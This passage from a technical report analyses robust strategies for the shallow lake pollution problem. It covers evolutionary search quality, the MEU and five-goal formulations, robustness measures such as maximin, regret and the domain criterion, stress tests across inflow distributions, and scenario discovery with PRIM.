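Scoring a strategy exactly under well-characterized uncertainty would require simulating it in all 10,000 states of the world. Singh and colleagues instead drew 100 of them at random each time Borg evaluated a strategy, which cut the work by a factor of a hundred. This let them evolve eight populations side by side, each for about 180 million evaluations. These 1.4 billion evaluations still cover only about two in every trillion possible strategies.

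A score from a sample of 100 states is noisy. If a strategy tips the lake in one state out of a hundred, more than a third of the samples will contain no such state, and the strategy will look safe in them. Singh and colleagues argue that the evolutionary search corrects for this because selection favors strategies whose scores vary little from sample to sample. They also simulated every final strategy in all 10,000 states and report only those results.

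The second simulation removes scores inflated by a lucky sample, but it cannot recover a good strategy that the search discarded after an unlucky one. Such errors were probably rare in this study. Under the baseline distribution, the average natural inflow over a century usually differs by only about 1 percent between two states of the world, so almost any sample of 100 states gives a strategy nearly the same score. A lake with more variable inflow would need a larger sample.

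### What a failed search looks like

Zatarain Salazar, Kwakkel and Witvliet (2024) describe several measures of search quality in *Evaluating the choice of radial basis functions in multiobjective optimal control applications*. Each compares the strategies from a run with a reference set, usually the best strategies known from all runs together, because nobody knows the true front. One measure is the average distance from the found strategies to the reference set. It is easy to satisfy because even fifty strategies bunched together at the low-phosphorus end would do well. Another is how far the found set would have to shift to dominate the reference set, which reveals gaps. A third, hypervolume, is the volume of the space of scores that the found strategies dominate. It is large only if the set is close to the reference set and spread out.

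Gaps in the results are the most dangerous failure for a town that relies on the search. If the search misses the strategies with moderate income and moderately clean water, the residents will see only two extremes and conclude that the lake allows no compromise. They cannot tell from the display whether the gap comes from the lake or from the algorithm.

The lake problem makes such failures likely. In Ward's code, each release can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.1, so a random strategy averages about 0.05 a year. With natural inflow of 0.02, the town can release at most about 0.026 a year without tipping the lake. Almost all strategies in the first population therefore tip the lake, and the search has to find the small safe region before it can explore trade-offs inside it. The best strategies for utility also lie close to the edge of that region, where a slightly higher release can sharply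 lower the score.

*Confronting tipping points* compares six algorithms on this four-goal problem: Borg, MOEA/D, ε-MOEA, NSGA-II, ε-NSGA-II and GDE3. The comparison covers the quality of the final set, the number of evaluations needed, the consistency between random starts and the sensitivity to the algorithm's settings. Only Borg performed well. Ward, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Confronting Decision Cliffs*, explain that such tests are worthwhile because an analyst who trusts the algorithm can concentrate on which goals and decisions to include.

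Reed co-developed Borg and co-wrote the comparison, so a test by other researchers would carry more weight. Nine years later, Zatarain Salazar, Hadka and colleagues (2024) published a partly independent one, *Diagnostic benchmarking of many-objective evolutionary algorithms for real-world problems*, in which they ran five algorithms on four applied problems, including the lake. Both developers of Borg took part, but so did Kalyanmoy Deb, who led the development of its rival NSGA-II. The team found that algorithms that do well on standard test problems can struggle on applied ones. They also warn that the settings recommended in the literature may not transfer to new problems, which applies to the lake study because Singh and colleagues used Borg's default settings.

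The ranking may not hold for every version of the lake problem. Zatarain Salazar, Kwakkel and Witvliet chose ε-NSGA-II for a version in which a rule sets each release from the observed phosphorus level, so there are only a handful of parameters to optimize instead of a hundred separate releases. They considered 100,000 evaluations per random start sufficient.

### Checks on the lake search

Singh and colleagues checked their search by running it from ten random seeds. They picked a compromise strategy from each resulting set by the same rule and plotted the ten release schedules with the band that encloses them. This compares only one strategy per run, from the middle of the set, so it would not reveal differences at the edges.

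Singh and colleagues also plotted the archive after 100, 100,000, 1 million, 100 million and 180 million evaluations, and judged that it had converged within 1 million. The final run was 180 times longer, so lack of computing time is unlikely to have limited the results. But an archive also stops changing when the search is stuck, and readers can't tell the two cases apart from a plot. They have published their code and main output files, so other researchers can redraw most of the figures, although parts of the code need the parallel version of Borg.

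### Three formulations under the baseline inflow

The three formulations gave 401 strategies in all: one from the deterministic formulation, one from MEU and 399 from the search with five goals. Their reliability (the share of clear years) was as follows.

| Formulation | Strategies | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, no uncertainty | 1 | 11% |
| Expected utility (MEU) | 1 | 98% |
| Five goals | 399 | 99–100% |

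Singh and colleagues call the first result a potential concern because environmental planners often ignore uncertainty. But the collapse may have a simpler cause, which is that natural inflow pushes total pollution past the safe limit. The average natural inflow is 0.02, half the average pollution under their single-objective strategy, so the strategy must release about 0.04 a year. That would be safe in a lake without natural inflow, where the limit is 0.046. With another 0.02 flowing in, the total is 0.06 and the lake tips in every state of the world. At a constant 0.06, it would pass 0.5 in year 22. The lake stays clear for only 11 years on average, which suggests that the town releases more than 0.04 in the early years, when discounting makes income most valuable.

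The deterministic formulation thus appears to leave out natural inflow, not only its variation. A planner who assumed an inflow of exactly 0.02 every year would release about 0.025, and the lake would settle at 0.191, nearly 0.09 below the threshold for that total inflow. The yearly variation in the baseline distribution would typically move the level by only about 0.005. The 11 percent shows the effect of omitting a source of phosphorus, and is weak evidence against planning with an average inflow.

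The 98 percent for MEU is less reassuring than it looks, because nearly every simulated lake ends the century above 0.5. Singh and colleagues report that the MEU strategy fails a requirement of 99 percent reliability in effectively all of the 10,000 states of the world, so nearly every lake must spend at least two years above that level. The lake cannot recover from it while natural inflow continues at 0.02, so those years must be the last two of the century. The 98 percent therefore cannot mean that 2 percent of the lakes are murky throughout and the rest never tip.

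The most likely cause is that the utility calculation stops at year 100. Suppose the lake is at 0.191 in year 95 and the town raises its release to 0.1 for the final five-year block. Phosphorus then passes 0.5 in year 99 and reaches 0.63 in year 100, which gives a reliability of exactly 98 percent. If the MEU strategy does this, it protects the lake for almost a century and then lets it become polluted in return for a few years of higher income. An analyst could test this by running the model for another twenty years.

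The strategies with five goals do better partly because reliability is itself one of the goals.

### Four strategies

Singh and colleagues singled out four strategies to stand for different groups of residents. The first is the MEU strategy. The other three come from the 399:

- The utility strategy does well on expected utility and on the utility of both present and future residents.
- The low-phosphorus strategy has the lowest average phosphorus in the set.
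- The compromise strategy has middling scores on most goals.

The scores below are percentages of the range of results for each goal, from 0 for the worst result to 100 for the best. A high phosphorus score therefore means a clean lake.

| Goal | MEU | Utility | Compromise | Low phosphorus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 103.7 | 92.6 | 62.1 | 5.1 |
| Average phosphorus | 0.8 | 11.9 | 59.0 | 100.0 |
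| Utility of present stakeholders | 52.6 | 86.1 | 72.1 | 22.1 |
| Utility of future stakeholders | 98.2 | 93.6 | 78.1 | 4.5 |
| Reliability | 0.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

A reliability score of 0 still means a reliability of 0.98, because the range is only 0.98 to 1.00. The ranges for expected utility (0.03 to 0.36) and average phosphorus (0.06 to 0.21) are much wider. When the scores are converted back to the original values, the MEU strategy has an expected utility of about 0.37 and average phosphorus of 0.21, and the compromise has about 0.23 and 0.12. By choosing the compromise over the MEU strategy, the town would give up more than a third of its expected utility to reduce phosphorus by about two fifths.

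First-year utility is close to 0.4 times the first release, so the scores also give an estimate of each strategy's first release. The utility strategy starts at roughly 0.09, the compromise at 0.07, MEU at 0.05 and the low-phosphorus strategy at 0.02. The first three start well above the 0.026 that the lake could absorb indefinitely. They can do this because the lake starts clean and phosphorus takes years to build up, but they have to cut their releases later.

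The MEU score of 103.7 for expected utility is a sign that the five-goal search was incomplete. A score above 100 means that MEU beats all 399 strategies on this goal, so none of them dominates it. Because MEU also satisfies the reliability constraint, a perfect search would have returned it or something at least as good. The gap is small, and a town can fill it by also running the single-goal search, as Singh and colleagues did.

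### How the compromise was chosen

Singh and colleagues used a max-min rule in place of a negotiation. The rule finds each strategy's worst score across the five goals and selects the strategy whose worst score is highest. The worst scores in the table are 0.0 for MEU, 11.9 for the utility strategy, 4.5 for the low-phosphorus strategy and 59.0 for the compromise. This rule compares scores across goals, unlike the maximin goal they had dropped earlier, which is based on the worst state of the world.

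They call the rule ad hoc and note that its main weakness is assuming everyone is willing to make equal sacrifices on every goal. People who depend on a public resource often care much more about avoiding disaster than about a little extra income.

The rule also depends on the worst strategies in the set, even if nobody wants them. The compromise scores 59 on phosphorus because its level, about 0.12, lies 59 percent of the way from the dirtiest strategy (0.21) to the cleanest (0.06). If the search had also kept a strategy with average phosphorus of 0.30, the same level would score 74. Phosphorus would then no longer be the compromise's weakest goal, and the rule might select a different strategy.

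### What the residents can learn from the set

A town that sees only the MEU strategy learns that it has the highest expected utility available, but not that its average phosphorus is nearly the highest in the whole set. Nor does the town learn that the utility strategy avoids the two murky years at the end and gives up only about a tenth of that expected utility. Singh and colleagues describe this as myopia, since a single optimum puts the town at an extreme of the available trade-offs without showing it the rest. A supporter of MEU could reply that any strategy that maximizes one quantity is likely to lie at an edge, and that residents who object to the result can change the weight on phosphorus damage. But residents need to see the alternatives to know whether they object.

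Across the set, strategies with higher expected utility also lead to more phosphorus, because the town earns money only by polluting. Under the strategy that is best for present residents, the town pollutes as much as it can in the first period, which lowers utility over the century. Expected utility and the utility of future residents can both be near their maximum only if the town makes no active effort to reduce phosphorus. Present and future residents therefore disagree mainly about when to pollute, while residents who want clean water prefer less pollution than either group.

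These disagreements remain among the 399 strategies. The search has already removed every dominated strategy, meaning any that all five groups could agree to reject, so if the town chooses one remaining strategy over another, at least one group is worse off. All the scores assume the baseline average inflow of 0.02.

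## Choosing a measure of robustness

Under the baseline inflow, each strategy from the search has one score per goal. Simulating the same strategy under other inflows produces many more scores, some good and some bad. The town needs a rule, called a measure of robustness, for judging the strategy from these scores. Two people who accept the same simulations can still prefer different strategies because they use different measures.

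### Three releases and three inflows

Suppose the town chooses a constant release, a, of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03, and natural inflow is also constant at one of these values. The table shows the yearly utility, 0.4·a − 0.08·X², once a lake that started clear has settled at its final phosphorus level, X. The steady-state simplification is this report's own, with b = 0.42 and q = 2 as in the 2015 study.

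| Release | Inflow 0.01 | Inflow 0.02 | Inflow 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0038 | 0.0033 | 0.0024 |
| 0.02 | 0.0073 | 0.0064 | −0.324 |
| 0.03 | 0.0104 | −0.320 | −0.332 |

In the three cells with large negative numbers, the total inflow is 0.05 or 0.06. Both exceed the limit of 0.0464, so the lake tips.

The simplification overstates the loss because a lake receiving 0.05 a year takes five decades to pass 0.5, and the steady-state figure leaves those decades out. Over a century, with discounting, a release of 0.02 with an inflow of 0.03 yields about −2.5, while the steady-state figure would add up to about −14. In a drier state, the town could gain at most about 0.15 by releasing 0.02 instead of 0.01, so the loss is still more than ten times the possible gain.

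### Worst case, regret and equal weights

Write u(x,s) for the utility of strategy x in state of the world s. The worst-case rule, or maximin, goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. It ranks each strategy by its lowest result and selects the highest of these:

maximize over x: minₛ u(x,s)

The user only has to list the states. The choice of strategy then depends entirely on the most extreme state in the list. For example, a strategy that yields 0.0024 in every state ranks above one that yields 0.0023 in the worst state and 0.05 in all the others.

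Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each result with the best result available in the same state:

minimize over x: maxₛ [ max over y of u(y,s) − u(x,s) ]

If natural inflow turns out to be 0.01, the driest state, a town that released 0.01 gets 0.0038 when it could have had 0.0104, so its regret is 0.0066. The analyst must supply a list of competing strategies as well as a list of states, and the regrets depend on which strategies are included. Adding a release of 0.035 raises the best result in the driest state to 0.0111, and the regret of releasing 0.01 rises to 0.0073.

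Equal weighting takes the plain average over the N states:

maximize over x: (1/N) Σₛ u(x,s)

The rule is also known as Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, because it treats all states as equally likely when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. The choice of which states to list therefore determines their probabilities, even though the analyst never assigns any explicitly. If the analyst adds three more dry states to the three in the table, the weight of the wettest state falls from a third to a sixth.

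| Release | Worst result | Largest regret | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.0066 | 0.0032 |
| 0.02 | −0.324 | 0.327 | −0.104 |
| 0.03 | −0.332 | 0.335 | −0.214 |

All three measures rank the releases in the same order, with 0.01 the best. The loss from tipping is about a hundred times any gain in income, so a measure that gives the tipped states much weight will favor a cautious release. Under a weighted average, 0.02 would rank above 0.01 only if the wettest state had a weight of about 1 percent or less.

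The agreement breaks down if the town can set its release in steps of 0.001. The worst-case rule then selects 0.015, while minimax regret and equal weighting both select 0.016. In the wettest state, the extra phosphorus from the last 0.001 costs more than it earns, and the worst-case rule considers only that state. The other two rules also count the income the town forgoes in drier states, so they favor raising the release to the last step before the lake tips. With an inflow of 0.03, a release of 0.016 brings the total to 0.046, about 1 percent below the limit. If natural inflow averages 0.031 instead, the lake will eventually tip at a release of 0.016 but not at 0.015. The worst-case and minimax regret rules are cautious about the listed states, but neither protects against a state slightly worse than the worst one listed.

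### Counting the states that pass

The domain criterion, which Martin Starr introduced in 1963, is the share of states in which a strategy meets a performance requirement r:

maximize over x: (1/N) Σₛ pass(x,s), where pass = 1 if u(x,s) ≥ r and 0 otherwise

This is a measure of satisficing. It fits the way many people talk about plans, since a water utility wants to meet demand and does not much care by how much. The user has to supply the requirement, and for the town the choice of release depends heavily on it:

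| Required yearly utility | Release 0.01 passes in | Release 0.02 passes in | Release 0.03 passes in | Best release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 3 states | 2 states | 1 state | 0.01 |
| 0.0030 | 2 states | 2 states | 1 state | 0.01 or 0.02 |
| 0.0035 | 1 state | 2 states | 1 state | 0.02 |
| 0.0080 | none | none | 1 state | 0.03 |

If the requirement is 0.0035, the domain criterion would lead the town to release 0.02, and the lake would collapse if inflow is 0.03. A release of 0.01 misses the requirement in two states, but by only 0.0002 and 0.0011, while a release of 0.02 misses it in one state by 0.33. The criterion ranks the release of 0.02 higher because it counts failures without regard to their size.

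McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, write that the criterion becomes more risk-averse as the user raises the requirement. The opposite happens in the lake example. The town can earn more income only by releasing more phosphorus, so a higher requirement leads to a riskier release. Their rule of thumb holds only where the safest plan can also meet the high requirement.

Adding a second requirement, that the lake must not tip, does not help. A strategy passes only if it meets every requirement, and a tipped lake already fails the one on utility, so 0.02 still passes in two states and 0.01 in one. The town could instead first reject any release that tips the lake in a listed state and then compare the rest. It could also require a release to pass in every state. A release does so only if its worst result meets the requirement, so the domain criterion then works like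 the worst-case rule.

An older variant, used in info-gap decision theory, measures how far conditions can move from a best estimate before the strategy fails. If the best estimate of inflow is 0.02 and the requirement is 0.002, a release of 0.01 passes until inflow reaches about 0.032, and a release of 0.02 passes until about 0.026, where the lake tips. The first release tolerates an error about twice as large. Radke, Yousefpour and colleagues (2017), in *Adopting robust decision-making to forest management under climate change*, call this local satisficing. For forests, they recommend the global version, which measures the share of all states in which a strategy passes. McPhail and colleagues exclude the local version because it depends on a best estimate, which people facing deep uncertainty may not have. Sniedovich (2022), a critic of info-gap theory, disputes their treatment of both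 the local version and the worst-case rule.

### Limited confidence in a best estimate

The limited-degree-of-confidence rule is for people who have a probability distribution but do not fully trust it. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, apply it to climate policy in this form:

maximize over x: β·E[u(x)] + (1 − β)·E[u(x) in the worst fraction q of outcomes]

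The first term is expected utility under the best-estimate distribution. The second is the average over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5 percent, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk. The weight β runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how much the user trusts the distribution. With β = 1, the rule is expected-utility maximization (MEU).

Earlier versions used the worst outcome in the second term. McInerney and colleagues replaced it for two reasons. The worst outcome depends on how many states the analyst draws, which is the problem that led Singh and colleagues to drop their maximin goal. It also doesn't account for the other bad outcomes, so a policy may improve the worst outcome without improving the second worst.

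To use the rule, the town must supply a distribution, β and q. Suppose its best estimate gives an inflow of 0.03 a probability of 0.5 percent and divides the rest equally between inflows of 0.01 and 0.02. A release of 0.02 then has a higher expected utility than a release of 0.01 (0.0052 against 0.0035). But the average over the worst 5 percent of outcomes is −0.027 for a release of 0.02 and 0.0032 for 0.01. With q at 5 percent, the town should release 0.02 only if β is above about 0.95. With q at 50 percent, 0.02 is better whenever β is above about 0.14, because the rare collapse has much less effect on the average of so many outcomes. A resident who sets β at 0.9 would thus favor releasing 0.01 if q is 5 percent and 0.02 if q is 50 percent. Asking residents how confident they are does not settle the decision, because q matters at least as much and has no everyday meaning.

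McInerney and colleagues also use a safety-first rule, which maximizes expected utility among the strategies whose average utility over the worst outcomes stays above a fixed minimum. With q at 5 percent and a minimum of zero, the rule excludes a release of 0.02 in this example. It replaces β with a minimum utility, which residents may find easier to discuss.

### The requirements in the lake study

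Singh and colleagues use the domain criterion with several requirements. A strategy scores 1 in a state of the world if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise, and its robustness is the percentage of states in which it scores 1:

Robustness = (100/N) Σᵢ r(i)

They set three requirements:

- Phosphorus stays below the critical level of 0.5 in at least 99 percent of years.
- Phosphorus stays within 0.75 of the critical level, or 0.375. The factor of 0.75 is a safety margin.
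- Utility is at least half the expected utility of the MEU strategy, or about 0.19.

The scores below are for the 10,000 states drawn from the baseline distribution. The phosphorus and utility figures are approximate because they are converted from the rounded ranges that Singh and colleagues give.

| Strategy | Reliability | Average phosphorus | Expected utility | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
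| MEU | 98% | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0% |
| Utility | almost 100% | 0.19 | 0.34 | 100% |
| Compromise | 100% | 0.12 | 0.23 | 100% |
| Low phosphorus | 100% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0% |

Every strategy easily meets the phosphorus requirement, so Singh and colleagues later tightened it to about 0.21, the highest level any strategy had reached at baseline. The low-phosphorus strategy fails because it earns too little, and the MEU strategy fails only because its reliability is too low.

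The MEU strategy misses the requirement by only about one percentage point in nearly every state, but its robustness score of 0 percent makes it look disastrous. If the requirement had been 97 percent, it would probably have scored close to 100. A graded measure such as average reliability would have shown a difference of two points between MEU and the compromise, rather than a hundred.

The two murky years behind the shortfall probably come from a jump in releases at the end of the century, which brings a large gain in utility. If the town has been releasing 0.025 a year with a natural inflow of 0.02, raising its release to 0.1 in the last five-year block increases its undiscounted utility over those years from about 0.035 to about 0.12, after subtracting the extra phosphorus damage. Singh and colleagues do not explain the shortfall in their text, but they plot the releases of all four strategies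 over time, and a jump in the last block of that plot would confirm this explanation.

If the explanation is right, the score has little to do with uncertainty, because the lake would tip even if the inflow were perfectly known. The requirement does reveal a real fault, since the strategy leaves the town with a lake that will stay murky. But a planner could correct that fault while still using MEU, by assigning a value to the state of the lake in year 100. Such a plan would probably pass all three requirements at baseline.

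The low-phosphorus strategy also scores 0 percent, although it keeps the lake clean throughout. Its expected utility is about an eighth of the MEU strategy's. Residents who care mostly about the water would hardly call it as fragile as a plan that lets the lake become eutrophic, but both get the same score. Singh and colleagues offer their definition as an illustration and say that analysts should elicit such requirements carefully in a real application.

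### How often measures disagree

Analysts have compared measures on real planning problems, mostly in water management. In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) tested two regret measures and two satisficing measures on a regional water supply in North Carolina. They found that the choice of measure, along with other choices of method, led to substantially different plans. McPhail and colleagues note that the two regret measures tended to give similar results.

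*Is robustness really robust?* (Giuliani and Castelletti, 2016) compares five rules for operating Lake Como in Italy, where managers must keep the lake low to prevent floods and full to irrigate farms. The rules are worst-case, minimax regret, equal weighting, maximax, which looks only at the best outcome, and Hurwicz, which uses a weighted mix of the best and worst outcomes. Giuliani and Castelletti treat each rule as an expression of optimism or pessimism. An analyst who picks a rule that does not match the managers' attitude can underestimate how well the system performs. In the table for the lake town, the Hurwicz rule selects a release of 0.03 if the worst outcome has a weight below about 2 percent, and 0.01 otherwise.

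McPhail and colleagues looked for the reasons robustness measures disagree by breaking every measure into three operations. The analyst first keeps the raw results or converts them to regrets or to passes and failures. The analyst then selects the states that count, such as the worst one or all of them, and finally combines the selected values into one number, such as their average or spread. The worst-case rule and equal weighting both use raw results and differ only in the states they count.

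They then ranked plans from three cases: 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply in 125 scenarios, 19 policies for Lake Como in 28 scenarios, and 11 plans for flood protection on the Waas, an imaginary Dutch river, in 3,000 scenarios. For each two measures, they calculated the percentage of pairs of plans that both put in the same order:

| Measures | Adelaide, supply | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
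|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting and minimax regret | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Worst case and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Worst case and equal weighting | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Worst case and best case | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |

Agreement is generally high, except in the comparison with the best case and in the Adelaide figures for the worst case. Many of the Adelaide plans never meet demand in their worst scenario, so their reliability there is zero and the worst-case rule cannot separate them. The low percentages in that column therefore come largely from ties and do not necessarily mean that the two measures would lead to opposite choices. A town would have the same difficulty if all its strategies tipped the lake in the wettest state, because the worst-case rule would rank them only by small differences in how murky the water gets.

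Two measures can agree on 98 percent of pairs and still rank different plans first. Eleven plans make 55 pairs, so 98 percent agreement means that the measures order one pair differently, and that pair may be the two best plans. The comparison also omits the domain criterion, which the lake study uses, so it provides no evidence about how that measure would compare with the others.

The largest disagreements involve measures of steadiness. One of them adds up how far a plan falls below its own median result in the worse half of the scenarios. For irrigation at Lake Como, it agrees with minimax regret on only 6 percent of pairs of plans, so the two measures rank the plans in nearly opposite order. A plan can be steady because it performs badly in every scenario.

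A related measure compares a strategy's result in the best-estimate state with its result in its worst state. Radke and colleagues list it as a form of regret and report that Kasprzyk and colleagues used it in the study that introduced MORDM. It can be misleading, even in the three-state example. If inflow rises from 0.02 to 0.03, yearly utility falls by about 0.0010 for a town that releases 0.01 and by about 0.0004 for a town that releases nothing. By this measure, releasing nothing is more robust, although releasing 0.01 gives higher utility in all three states.

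### Advice on choosing

Researchers who have compared measures agree that none suits every decision, but their advice differs. Herman and colleagues recommend a satisficing measure that covers several goals, with requirements that the analyst carefully elicits from stakeholders. Singh and colleagues use this type of measure, but Reed worked on both studies, so the two do not support it independently. Radke and colleagues made a similar recommendation after reviewing the literature. They also used an invented choice among four tree species in ten climate scenarios to show that different measures can lead to different conclusions.

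Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five measures on a policy for moving Europe to sustainable energy and recommended using several at once. They found it especially useful to report a policy's average result and the spread around it as two separate numbers, because this shows how much average performance people would give up for a steadier outcome. However, this gives every goal two scores, which makes the list of goals longer. The documentation for a software library, *rapid.robustness.analysis package*, describes functions that show how rankings change when the analyst switches measures or scenarios, so comparing measures takes little extra work once the simulations exist.

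McPhail and colleagues match the measure to the decision. If a plan must meet a fixed requirement, such as a city's demand for water, they suggest counting the scenarios in which it does. If people worry about spending too much on infrastructure they may not need, regret is more suitable. The more severe a failure would be, the more weight the measure should give to bad scenarios. McInerney and colleagues do not recommend any rule, because they see the choice as a value judgment and think an analyst should only show what follows from each choice.

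For an irreversible lake, the tipping threshold is the hard limit, and crossing it is the most severe failure. The three-state example suggests limiting the share of states in which the lake tips, and applying that limit separately, before any requirement on income. The town would then compare the remaining strategies by regret or average utility. It would also need to leave a margin below the threshold, because both measures favor the largest release that does not tip the lake in any listed state.

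## Stress-testing the strategies

The search scored every strategy only under the baseline inflow, so Singh and colleagues re-evaluated the strategies under states of the world that the search did not use. They took the 399 strategies from the five-goal search, added the expected-utility (MEU) strategy, and simulated each one in 10,000 states from each of nine inflow distributions, for a total of 36 million simulated centuries. Because the town cannot adjust its releases, a plan made for an inflow of 0.02 stays in force even if the inflow turns out to be 0.03.

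### Results under nine distributions

When average inflow is 0.01, the whole set of strategies does better, and the spread of the inflow makes almost no difference. When average inflow is 0.03, scores get much worse on both income and phosphorus, and the spread starts to matter. The range of results changes considerably for four of the five goals. The exception is presumably first-year utility, which depends on the first release and hardly on the inflow.

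The MEU and utility strategies tip the lake before year 20 in all 30,000 states with an average inflow of 0.03. The compromise strategy tips it in 2 of the 90,000 states. Both states come from the distribution with the highest mean and the widest spread, and in both the lake tips after year 40.

Strategies that met the performance requirements in nearly 100 percent of the baseline states, including the utility strategy, now meet them in about 67 percent. The compromise stays close to 100 percent. The MEU strategy can pass in at most a third of the states, because it already failed the reliability requirement at 0.02 and lets the lake become eutrophic at 0.03. The low-phosphorus strategy's expected utility is still too low, because removing all phosphorus damage would raise it by only about 0.01.

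Singh and colleagues conclude that the two strategies that favor utility lose both the clean water and the income, because a murky lake has low utility. Only a small group of the 400 strategies remains highly robust.

### Why the failures come in thirds

The first five years explain much of this. The table uses first releases estimated from each strategy's first-year utility and assumes the same inflow every year.

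| Strategy | First release | Phosphorus after 5 years, inflow 0.02 | Phosphorus after 5 years, inflow 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEU | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Utility | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Compromise | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Low phosphorus | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| *Tipping threshold if the town then stops releasing* | | *0.453* | *0.400* |

With an inflow of 0.03, the utility strategy raises phosphorus to 0.44 by year 5, above the threshold of 0.400. The lake would then pass 0.5 in year 11 even if the town stopped all releases. Yearly variation in inflow, even with the widest spread, typically changes the level after five years by only about 0.008. That is too little to bring it back below the threshold, so the strategy fails in all 30,000 states.

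The lake becomes eutrophic more slowly under the MEU strategy. If the town cut its release to 0.025 after the first block, total inflow would be 0.055, above the 0.0464 that the lake can absorb, and phosphorus would pass 0.5 in year 21. Phosphorus passes 0.5 a little sooner under the actual strategy, so the town probably releases somewhat more than 0.025 in the second block.

The compromise leaves the lake at 0.33, below the threshold, but the lake recovers only if the town then nearly stops releasing phosphorus. Over the century, the compromise has about the same average phosphorus and expected utility as a constant release of 0.016, the largest constant release that is safe at an inflow of 0.03. The compromise therefore seems to release nearly as much phosphorus as the wettest lake in the test can absorb.

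The spread of inflows matters only when the lake settles close to its threshold. With a release of 0.01 and an inflow of 0.03, the lake settles at 0.143, well below its threshold of 0.333, and even the widest spread typically moves the level by only about 0.006. With a release of 0.016, the lake settles at 0.21, the threshold is 0.26, and the same spread moves the level by about 0.012. A run of wet years can then push the lake past its threshold, which would explain why the compromise's only two failures come from the widest spread.

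At each of the three average inflows, a strategy either passes in nearly all 30,000 states or fails in nearly all of them, so its robustness is close to 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. Testing a strategy in all 90,000 states therefore adds little to running it once at each average inflow, unless the strategy is close to a limit.

Singh and colleagues report that the utility strategy causes eutrophication in 33 percent of the sampled states. This is a share of the sample, not the probability that the lake will tip. Including a fourth average of 0.005 would have lowered the figure to 25 percent, while including 0.04 instead would have raised it to 50 percent. A Bayesian would answer that the town should therefore weight the averages.

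The compromise strategy's robustness depends on the list in the same way. At an inflow of 0.04, a first release of 0.07 brings the lake to 0.38 after five years, above the threshold of 0.333 for natural inflow alone. The lake would become eutrophic, and the strategy's robustness would fall from about 100 to about 75 percent.

### Robust strategies with fragile neighbors

The strategies closest to the compromise have medium or low robustness, and Singh and colleagues warn against assuming that a strategy is robust because a similar one is. For example, at an inflow of 0.03, first releases of 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09 leave the lake at 0.33, 0.38 and 0.44 after five years. The baseline scores of the three strategies would differ only slightly, but the third pushes the lake past the threshold. If residents negotiate a small change to a robust strategy, the analyst has to test the new version from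 scratch.

The max-min rule picked the compromise schedule using only baseline scores, so the schedule's success in the stress test was partly luck. Ten random starts of the search produced ten different compromise schedules, but Singh and colleagues report stress-test results for only one. Because neighboring schedules are so fragile, some of the others may fail in the wettest third.

### The tighter phosphorus requirement

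For the stress test, Singh and colleagues added the eight other inflow distributions and tightened the phosphorus limit from 0.375 to about 0.21. The drop from 100 to 67 percent therefore reflects both changes, but the new limit probably contributed little. A lake that tips before year 20 spends most of the century near 2, so it fails either limit. A lake that stays clear can't settle above 0.234, the highest clear level possible under any constant inflow. The two limits give different results mainly for strategies that hold the lake within a few hundredths of that level. Rerunning the stress test with the old limit would take little effort and would show how much the new one contributed.

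### Scenario discovery

Plots were enough in the lake study because only the inflow varied. With five or ten uncertain factors, an analyst needs scenario discovery to describe when a policy fails with a few simple rules. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, describes a scenario as a vulnerability of a policy, meaning a set of states of the world in which the policy does poorly. This reverses the usual order of scenario planning, where people write a few stories about the future and then ask how a plan would do in each.

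*Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes the procedure in three main steps. First, the analyst samples combinations of the uncertain factors and runs the model for each one. The analyst then labels the runs of interest, for example all those in which the lake tips. Finally, an algorithm looks for a set of factor ranges, called a box, that contains mostly labelled runs.

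Two numbers describe how good a box is:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

A box with low coverage misses many of the failures, and a box with low density includes many successes. The third criterion is interpretability, which analysts usually measure by the number of factors that the box restricts. The three criteria conflict. A larger box catches more failures but also more successes, and restricting more factors makes the box harder to explain.

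### The Patient Rule Induction Method

The most common algorithm for scenario discovery is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999 for finding regions of a dataset with unusually high values. Researchers at the RAND Corporation later adapted it to scenario discovery, and Bryant and Lempert described the approach in 2010.

PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. In the first phase, peeling, it compares the possible cuts of a thin slice from either end of each factor's range, so with five factors there are ten possible cuts. Each slice holds a fixed share α of the runs in the box, often 5 or 10 percent. PRIM makes the cut that leaves the highest density and repeats until the box is down to a minimum size. In the second phase, pasting, it adds thin slices back at the edges if they raise the density.

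The method is called patient because it removes only a little data at a time. With α at 10 percent, it takes about seven cuts to halve the data, so one bad cut has a limited effect. The main alternative, Classification and Regression Trees (CART), divides the data in two at each step, using the best split available.

### A small worked box

If the town releases a steady 0.01, the lake stays clear at all three average inflows when b = 0.42. To test this strategy when the removal rate b is also uncertain, we can combine five values of b with five constant inflows (0.010 to 0.030 in steps of 0.005), which gives 25 cases. A case counts as a failure if the total inflow is more than the lake can absorb, so that the lake eventually tips.

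| Removal rate b | Largest safe natural inflow | Inflows at which the lake tips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.006 | all five |
| 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.015 and above |
| 0.35 | 0.022 | 0.025 and 0.030 |
| 0.40 | 0.032 | none |
| 0.45 | 0.044 | none |

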